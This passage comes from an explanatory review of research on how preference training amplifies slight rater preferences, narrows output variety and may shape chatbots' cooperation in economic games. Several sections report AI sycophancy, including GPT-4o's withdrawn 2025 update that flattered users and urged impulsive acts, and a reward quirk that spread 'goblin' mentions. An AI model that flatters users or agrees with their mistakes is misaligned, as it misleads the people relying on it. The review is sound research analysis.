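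This is good evidence for the amplification premise, because the same procedure moved behaviour in whichever direction the reward favoured. But the evidence is about sycophancy, and the effect on politeness could be larger or smaller.

### Why real training may stop short

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which actual training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues point out that reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and that the chatbot's capacity and the available computing power limit the optimisation. A chatbot also answers many kinds of question with one set of internal settings, so it can't adjust its manner for each prompt independently.

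Developers may also deliberately stop training early. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns that pushing too hard for reward can leave a model repeating nearly identical sentences. The researchers tracked the gap in reward between the model's preferred and rejected answers, and kept the version where it was widest, just before variety collapsed. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some ordinary text prediction into the optimisation to protect the model's other skills, which also changes the final model.

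Politeness is also only one of many things that affect a reward, so a courteous but wrong answer may score below a blunt and correct one. The 98 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for any real chatbot, but it does show that a model can be polite in nearly every reply even if the raters who prefer politeness are not close to unanimous.

### How tuning narrows variety

The same arithmetic applies to every feature that raters slightly prefer, such as the use of one synonym rather than another. Slocum and colleagues asked a tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it often gave the doctor the same name. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that already have a high probability under base models, even among equally correct ones. Typical answers may therefore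 have two advantages, a high starting probability and a high reward.

Researchers disagree about whether the divergence penalty protects variety. Rafailov and colleagues say it helps maintain variety, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss. In the worked example, removing the penalty would make the model polite every time, so the penalty does preserve some variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every reply with a nonzero starting probability still has a nonzero probability at the optimum, but users wouldn't notice the added variety from a reply that appears once in a million answers.

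*ARMOR* (2026) explains why the penalty does so little. The penalty discourages replies that the starting model would rarely have given, but it doesn't directly punish the tuned model for dropping replies that the starting model gave often. If it were averaged over the starting model's replies instead, it would rise without limit as curt replies disappeared.

Slocum and colleagues propose separating the reward for variety from the pull towards the starting model. With the variety setting at 1, their method would leave the model in the worked example polite 60 per cent of the time even at β = 0.1. In their experiments, writing quality began to fall at that setting, so they recommend a compromise between variety and quality.

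Experiments on real models confirm that tuned models usually give less varied answers than base models, but their results differ on which stage of tuning is responsible. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked models each factual question repeatedly and counted how often all the answers were similar enough in wording to form a single group. This happened for 1.0 per cent of questions with the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 28.5 per cent with the tuned version. Because this comparison covers all the tuning at once, it can't show which stage caused the difference.

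Liu measured the stages separately for another model, Zephyr. The rate rose from zero in the base model to 1.5 per cent after training on example answers, then to 4.0 per cent after training on preferences. In Tulu 3, which was trained with a different recipe, the final rate was only 0.5 per cent. Training on preferences seems to have narrowed Zephyr's answers more than training on examples did, but the effect can be very small with a different recipe.

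In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

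| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The two complete versions, Think and Instruct, lost about the same amount of variety, but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss in Think to its example answers, which came from only two other models. Instruct started from the Think model after that first stage, then learned from a wider range of examples, which restored some of the variety before preference training reduced it again. The stage at which variety is lost therefore seems to depend on the training data.

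The tuned models' vocabulary was as varied as the base model's, or more varied, but the effective number of different meanings among 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. In creative writing it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

A model's answers may become similar to one another even without raters. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) collected 50 answers from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 to each of 100 open-ended requests. Most sets of answers were already very similar after the models had learned from example answers, and training on preferences made them only a little more similar.

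To find out where the similarity came from, Fortier and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and some metaphors, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the model compared it to a river, not a sandwich, in 48 per cent of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change this. They conclude that example answers mostly draw out preferences that the base model already has. They also got base models to converge on favourite answers through prompting alone.

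Training on example answers doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's answers can start out too varied or too uniform, and that training on examples can correct either problem.

The uniformity of a chatbot's replies isn't enough to identify its cause. GPT-4 gave exactly $50 in every dictator game. A strongly amplified preference would produce this result, but so could a habit learned from the example answers or the original training text.

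### Training without a human rating each answer

Many developers now skip parts of the 2022 procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses no separate reward model. Instead, the chatbot learns directly from the pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

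This works because the formula for the optimum can be turned round to give the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so the chatbot's own probabilities can replace a reward model. In the worked example, a model that is polite 98.3 per cent of the time gives 57.7 polite replies for each curt one. The logarithm of 57.7 is 4.05, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives the reward gap of 0.405. By DPO's measure, this model matches the raters' 60 per cent preference exactly, even though it is almost always polite. DPO is simpler than the older procedure and requires less computation, but in theory it amplifies preferences just as much.

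Another change is to use AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers and people supply only a written list of principles for it to apply. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this could keep raters' biases out of the reward, and cite Constitutional AI as an example. The optimisation is the same as before, so training can still amplify a preference for courtesy if the principles include courtesy or the judging model scores courteous answers slightly higher.

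Olmo 3 Instruct shows how much a recent training recipe can differ from the one in 2022. Its example answers came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and GPT models judged some of its preference pairs. Its reinforcement learning stage based rewards on answers that a program can check and used no divergence penalty. "Human feedback" describes this procedure only loosely, and any politeness in the resulting model may come from another chatbot.

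Developers can also reward a particular personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this went wrong with "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI later checked, the reward added to encourage this style scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

The word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, although nobody had intended to reward its use. By GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

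The habit also spread beyond the personality that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI says that the reward made the word more common and that some of the model's answers were then used as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Training of GPT-5.5 had started before OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward.

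Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of a small preference in a reward becoming a conspicuous habit in a commercial chatbot. OpenAI does not say whether human ratings contributed to the Nerdy reward, so the case supports the premise about amplification but shows nothing about raters' tastes. It also shows that a habit can spread to conversations where nobody rewarded it. Courtesy might spread in the same way, but mentions of goblins only spread from one style of answer to another, a much smaller change than going from polite wording to cooperation in a game.

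## What human raters reward

The premise that raters favour "polite and accommodating" answers makes two separate claims, since a rater can prefer courteous answers and still want to know when she is wrong. Research has concentrated on whether raters reward agreement, because a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user gives false answers. There is much less evidence on whether they reward courtesy.

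### Instructions to raters

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer followed the user's intention, and a harmless one avoided harms such as abusive, threatening or offensive language. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Contractors could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer only if it was much more helpful and the stakes were low. Under these rules, a contractor would mark down an insult but would also choose an unwelcome correction over a pleasing falsehood.

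However, these rules applied to the final evaluations. When the contractors compared answers for training, they prioritised helpfulness, which left them more room to favour whatever would satisfy the user.

Anthropic described its procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers wanted to draw on intuitions that people have but can't easily put into rules, but they did tell the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. They think this is probably why their models became somewhat more honest. They judged the crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on whether their choices matched anyone else's.

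Both companies' instructions discourage flattery. If the resulting data still favour it, the preference probably came from the raters, or from how they interpreted "helpful".

### Agreement in the preference data

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, concision and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected which answer the crowdworker chose when the other features were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

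Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. These effects were modest. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise equal, raters would choose the one that agreed with the user at most about 56% of the time.

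This analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that distinction. A language model graded each answer from 0, a strong challenge to the user's claim, to 6, an explicit endorsement, and also labelled whether the claim was valid. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied this to three datasets:

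- **HH-RLHF** is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used.
- **Chatbot Arena** contains votes by members of the public, who compare answers that usually come from two different models.
- **Community Alignment** contains the choices of annotators in five countries and is meant to capture a range of values.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did. The gap is in percentage points.

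| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. A 59 per cent preference is weak, but it is close to the 60 per cent preference that training could in theory turn into near-universal behaviour.

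Agreement is often the right response. For example, a chatbot should agree with a user who says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The next table shows the gap for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
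| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. This is fair for Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred less agreement in several cases where agreement was doubtful. It is less convincing for Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The voters there were ordinary users with no instructions to reward honesty.

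The researchers also suggest that a model could learn to agree with users in general even when raters reward accuracy. If most users in a dataset are right, the accurate responses will mostly be ones that agree with the user. The researchers audited the data but did not train models on it, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Convincing falsehoods and plain corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement directly against accuracy. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white, and imagined a user stating each one and asking for a comment. One reply only corrected the user, another also explained the correction, and a third agreed persuasively.

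The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a user's misconception higher than bare corrections 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored explained corrections higher than agreeing replies, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 per cent of the time.

These figures describe a reward model that had learned partly from human choices and partly from another model's, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to truth 95 per cent of the time. The comparison also favoured the agreeing replies, because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. A preference for fuller answers could therefore explain part of the result.

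When crowdworkers compared replies that agreed with a misconception to replies that corrected it and explained why, they tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and the misconceptions weren't their own, so those who chose the wrong reply may simply have found it convincing. This part of the experiment is better evidence that raters can be fooled than that they like being agreed with.

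### Courtesy with other things equal

Testing whether raters reward courtesy for its own sake would require comparing polite and less polite answers of equal length and correctness. The regression by Sharma and colleagues comes close. It included "polite", "friendly" and "empathetic" as features and controlled for GPT-4's judgements of truthfulness and conciseness, but not for the actual length of the answers.

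The researchers do not discuss politeness, friendliness and empathy individually, but the limit of about 6 points applies to them too. Politeness alone could raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to at most 56 per cent. If the answer were also friendlier and more empathetic, and each feature had the largest possible effect, it would win about 67 per cent of the time. The real effects may be much smaller.

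The Meta study can't settle the question because its scale measures agreement, so a curt "Yes, obviously" scores higher than a kind and careful correction.

The claim that raters reward courtesy itself is an inference. It is reasonable, since InstructGPT's rules gave contractors grounds to mark down abusive answers, and training can amplify a slight preference. But raters who penalise insults don't necessarily reward extra thanks and apologies, so their ratings might produce a chatbot that is merely civil.

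### What users' approval adds

Hired raters usually compare two answers to someone else's question. After a chatbot's release, companies can also collect reactions from users, who may be asking about their own marriage or business plan. These users have more reason than hired raters to enjoy hearing that they are right.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The human answers in their 2025 preprint of the same title came from advice columnists and popular replies on Reddit.

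One of the preprint's tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had blamed the writer. The models said that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The sample included no writers whom readers had excused, so the test can't show whether the models would also blame such people. A model that gave random verdicts would also have excused about half of these writers, so the comparison with human advice is better evidence that chatbots are lenient.

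In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life over eight rounds with a chatbot set either to endorse their actions or not to. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

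Another 804 participants read a single reply about an invented conflict and also rated sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher. The effects held whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, which suggests that people were responding to the endorsement and not just to a human-sounding style. The published article reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

A company that trained on such ratings would reward flattery, even though the flattery made people less inclined to apologise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company did something similar with an update to GPT-4o. It began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

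The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who has since left OpenAI, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not report testing the thumbs-up reward separately. The episode is therefore good evidence that a change in training can make a widely used chatbot sycophantic, but weaker evidence that users' ratings were the main cause.

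Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because a small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it.

### When a language model does the rating

When a language model replaces the human rater, its instructions can introduce the same preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

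The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, under rules that emphasised either one of 20 such values or its opposite. They tested each copy on messages that a good assistant should object to. Copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The gap was positive for all 20 values and grew during training. It was 6 percentage points for supportiveness.

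A difference of 3 points is small, particularly since the researchers had searched for values likely to cause the problem. For 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. A developer who asks an AI judge to reward kindness may also get some flattery, depending on how the rules define kindness.

### Training a model to be warm

Politeness and agreement may also be connected inside the model, so that rewarding one increases the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this with five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing the facts, then trained each model to imitate the warmer replies.

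The warm models made more factual mistakes than the original models. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 4.9 points higher on trivia, and 7.4 points higher on average across four tests. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad without stating a false belief.

Training on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style had no such effect. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Prompting a model to be warm, instead of training it, had weaker and less consistent effects.

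The experiment shows that changing a model's manner can change what it tells people, but it doesn't show whether raters caused this in commercial chatbots. The training involved no raters, and Ibrahim and colleagues mention raters who reward warmth over correctness only as one possible explanation. Their idea of warmth also included "validating language". A reply that validates the user's feelings is already somewhat accommodating, so the models may have learned to agree from the examples, and not from friendliness alone. Training on replies that are courteous but never validating might produce a smaller effect.

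### Refusals, corrections and attempts to reduce flattery

Raters also reward answers that do not accommodate the user, which is an obvious objection to the premise. In high-stakes cases, InstructGPT's rules would put a refusal above a harmful answer, however helpful the harmful one was. Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness helped an answer win, and crowdworkers usually preferred a well-explained correction to a persuasive falsehood. In HH-RLHF, the answer that agreed less with the user won a quarter of all comparisons.

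The objection is good against the word "accommodating" but has little force against "polite", because a chatbot can refuse or correct someone politely. Training that rewards all of these things could produce a courteous assistant that will disagree with people.

A chatbot's willingness to please users may depend on the subject and on its training. Sharma and colleagues found that as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But some sycophancy existed before this stage, so the text or example answers the model had learned from earlier must have contributed too. In a separate test, the researchers took the reward model that scored answers during this training and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. This made some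 kinds of sycophancy less common.

Better ratings can help reduce flattery. In one experiment on the hardest misconceptions, a judge chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic. When the judge was Claude 2's reward model, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25 per cent with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth but could choose only among the answers the model wrote.

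OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by changing the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also announced changes to its training methods. In its longer account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over bad behaviour even when users like the model. It published that account no more than a week after the withdrawal began, too early to show whether these measures worked.

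Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, the same set of about 3,300 messages. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Frequent flattery is therefore not an unavoidable result of turning a language model into an assistant. But the study did not compare models before and after a company tried to reduce flattery, so it can't show which measures, if any, caused the differences in rates.

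Models with low rates of sycophancy can also become more sycophantic in use. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to it. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that how certain a user claims to be affects how sycophantic the reply is.

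### Flattering a user and cooperating with a stranger

None of these studies measured the kind of cooperation tested in economic games. Sycophancy is directed at the person in the conversation, who may reward it with a good rating. In a prisoner's dilemma, the other player benefits from the chatbot's cooperation but doesn't read its answers or rate them. The chatbot also gives up no payoff by being sycophantic, whereas cooperating in a single round of the game means accepting a lower one.

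Sycophancy and cooperation can conflict. Suppose a woman is about to play one round against a stranger and tells her assistant that she plans to defect because she is sure he will too. A sycophantic assistant would call this sensible. An assistant that cared about the joint payoff would point out that both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar in conversations about real disputes. Their sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the non-sycophantic one did, and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view. It accommodated the user partly by neglecting someone who was absent. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to treat flattery as a mild form of altruism.

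If raters like answers that seem considerate, that same preference could lead them to reward a chatbot both for reassuring a worried user and for proposing an equal split. In a game experiment, the researcher gives the instructions. A chatbot that has learned to give answers people approve of might cooperate because people usually approve of fair choices, whatever happens to the other player.

A researcher could test whether a chatbot cooperates to please her by telling it before the game that she admires players who take every advantage. If it is trying to please her, it should defect more often than it would without the remark. If it cooperates just as much, sycophancy is a less likely explanation.

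## Whether training for polite answers also produces cooperative choices

The people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly judge replies to ordinary requests for things like a recipe or a cover letter, and seldom see a move in a prisoner's dilemma. If their ratings made GPT-4 cooperative, the model must have learned something general from ordinary replies and applied it to games.

But cooperation doesn't always carry over even from one game to another. Affonso found that models that often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma demanded no less than other models when they bargained.

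Outside researchers can't easily test GPT-4 before and after tuning because OpenAI has not released the base version. But the developers of several smaller models publish a copy from each stage of training.

### Seven families of models before and after tuning

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, ran this test on seven families of small open models. In each family, they tested the base model, the version trained on example answers, and a version the developer had trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, with 84 sets of payoffs in total. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and showed either up to two or up to forty past rounds.

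The table gives the average cooperation rate (%) in five of the games for players who could see up to forty past rounds.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After example answers | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a common pot | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Common resource | Take less from a shared stock | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with three players | Pay to benefit the two others | 54 | 14 | 10 |
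| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets, when one volunteer is enough | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance game | Join a project that succeeds only if enough others join | 87 | 76 | 78 |

Tuned versions cooperated less than base models in all of these games, the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. Most of the drop occurred during training on example answers, before preference training.

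The traveller's dilemma was an exception. In this game, each player claims a sum and the lowest claimant gets a bonus, so everyone is tempted to undercut the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average claim rose from 40 in base models to 67 after training on example answers, then fell to 62 after further training.

The length of the visible record explains part of the gap between base models and fully tuned ones. Showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models trained on example answers, and 11 points in models trained further. Liu and colleagues suggest that two players who answer defection with defection may keep each other from returning to cooperation. But across the five games in the table, fully tuned models cooperated about 30 points less than base models. The longer record accounts for only about 10 of those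 points, so most of the gap would probably remain with a short record.

Some of the base models' cooperation may be close to random. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated between 52.9 and 54.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, even as the total benefit to the other players fell from 2.4 times what the giver gave up to 1.1 times. If so, the models had little disposition to cooperate before tuning, which replaced near-random choices with deliberate defection. But random choice doesn't explain every game, since base models volunteered in 76 per cent of cases and did so less often when volunteering meant giving up more.

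Tuned versions generally responded more to incentives. As players lost more by contributing to the common pot, cooperation fell by about 3 points in base models and 10 in tuned ones. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed every version the same past moves and changed only what the prompt said about the future. In the common-resource game, models showed more restraint when told that another round was likely than when told that this round was the last. The difference was 6 points in base models, 14 after training on example answers and 25 after further training. Perhaps tuning taught these models to read the rules of a game more closely, which made them more likely to detect that defecting brings a higher payoff.

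An older study, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), offers a similar hint. It found that assigning a role, such as game theorist, tended to have no significant effect on versions of GPT-3 without instruction tuning.

The most favourable result for the usual explanation comes from games with a single decision, which are closer to GPT-4's opening moves. When Liu and colleagues compared the two tuned versions in these games, further training on preferences or rewards raised contributions in the public goods game by 8.6 points on average. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma changed little, falling by 1.7 points, and results in the other games varied widely between model families. The advantage in the public goods game disappeared in repeated play.

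All these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), and a larger model might respond differently. The last stage of training also wasn't always based on people's preferences. One of the seven families, DeepSeekMath, specialises in mathematics. In another, Nemotron-Cascade, Liu and colleagues followed seven stages of training and found that instruction-following practice after RLHF raised cooperation again. "Tuning" therefore covers several kinds of training, some of which can raise cooperation while others lower it.

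### Ten matches with small models

Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, argues from a comparison of models that the cooperative tendency is "not purely RLHF". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with each other in about 95 per cent of rounds, and copies of Claude Sonnet did so in every round. Two small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, also cooperated in every round of the ten matches each played. With Llama 3.1 8B, both players cooperated in only 52.8 per cent of rounds, and one betrayed the other in 35.8 per cent.

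Jeong concludes that cooperation doesn't simply increase with the amount of RLHF or the size of the model. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because each small model played only ten matches. The models also differ in developer, size and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. Jeong acknowledges this and plans to compare base and tuned versions of the same model.

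Selfish players also had a good reason to cooperate in this game. Each round had an 85 per cent chance of leading to another, so a match lasted 6.7 rounds on average. Two cooperators earned 3 points each per round, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5. Against a tit-for-tat partner, who retaliates after each defection, a player who always cooperates earns about 20 points per match and one who always defects earns about 10.7. Cooperating is the better of these two strategies, although Jeong calls the models' cooperation strategically suboptimal.

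Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on cooperation than any difference between the Claude models. When Jeong told one copy of Haiku to "win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other to play a solid defence, cooperation fell from about 95 to about 20 per cent, though neither instruction mentioned defecting. A few words in the prompt could therefore outweigh whatever training had contributed to Haiku's cooperation.

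### Looking for cooperation inside the network

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity of a base model and its tuned version, rather than their play. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. A technique called the logit lens estimates which word the model would choose if it stopped after a given layer.

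In a prisoner's dilemma, the tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct leaned towards "Defect" for the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 per cent near the end and fell to 39 per cent in the last layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that this late rise is already present before instruction tuning, which only adjusts it.

If that is right, at least one model had a cooperative tendency before anyone trained it to be an assistant. But the logit lens predicted models' choices poorly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that its final reading ranks three models in the same order as the choices those models make when reasoning step by step, but their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final reading, at 82 per cent, yet it defected in almost every round when it reasoned. They measure distance from mutual defection, so a distance of zero means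 mutual defection, but they mistakenly describe this model's zero as full cooperation.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the names of the options. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked only for an action, three larger models chose "Cooperate" in every round. When the options were named "Circle" and "Square", they cooperated in only 36 to 52 per cent of rounds. In six randomly generated dilemmas with those neutral names, they cooperated 0 to 39 per cent of the time.

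A preference that depends on the word "Cooperate" is hardly a general disposition to help the other player. But the word can't explain why GPT-4 cooperated in the study by Mei and colleagues, because the options in that game were "push" and "pull".

### Altruism and inaction in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to make or advise on decisions in realistic dilemmas. In their first study, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. Some dilemmas set a person's own interest against the greater good, as a public goods game does. In others, the action with the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule.

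Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study with 490 people confirmed this bias and found that all the models except GPT-4o, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question could change their advice. A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when a man asks whether he should report a colleague and when he asks whether he should keep quiet.

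PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that these biases appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of moral dilemma.

Cheung and colleagues traced some of the biases to the tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. This supports part of the third premise, since it suggests that training on answers can change a model's moral judgements. But omission bias isn't a form of cooperation, and a general preference for inaction would, if anything, make a model less likely to volunteer for a shared task. The finding about altruism comes from comparing chatbots with people, so it cannot show whether tuning made the models altruistic.

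### Training GPT-4o to be selfish or moral

Another approach is to train a chatbot on games and see how its choices change. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They first compared the original model with 112 people in three games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

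The original GPT-4o cooperated far more than people and hardly responded to the payoffs. As first player, 18 to 43 per cent of people cooperated, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o cooperated in 94 to 100 per cent of its sessions. In one version, a second player whose partner had cooperated could earn 90 points by defecting or 45 by cooperating. In that position, GPT-4o cooperated 90 per cent of the time and people 15 per cent. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference to GPT-4o's choices.

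GPT-4o did respond to payoffs in one case. In the ultimatum game it almost always accepted offers, but its acceptance rate fell to 54 per cent when the offer gave it only 15 points and the other player 85.

GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time as first player, but predicted that only 53 per cent of other players would do so in that role. Its cooperation was therefore not based on a prediction that others would cooperate too. Lu and colleagues think it may be following a fixed rule, something like "cooperate when possible".

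They then trained two copies of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, all from the prisoner's dilemma. The examples for the selfish copy chose whatever maximised its own expected payoff. For the moral copy, they maximised this value:

value = ½ × own expected payoff + ½ × own payoff if the other player followed the same strategy

The second half of the formula represents the moral question "What if everyone did this?" The table shows the percentage of the time people and each version made the cooperative choice.

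| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate as first player | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after the partner cooperated | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust game: invest | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: return money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accept the offer | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

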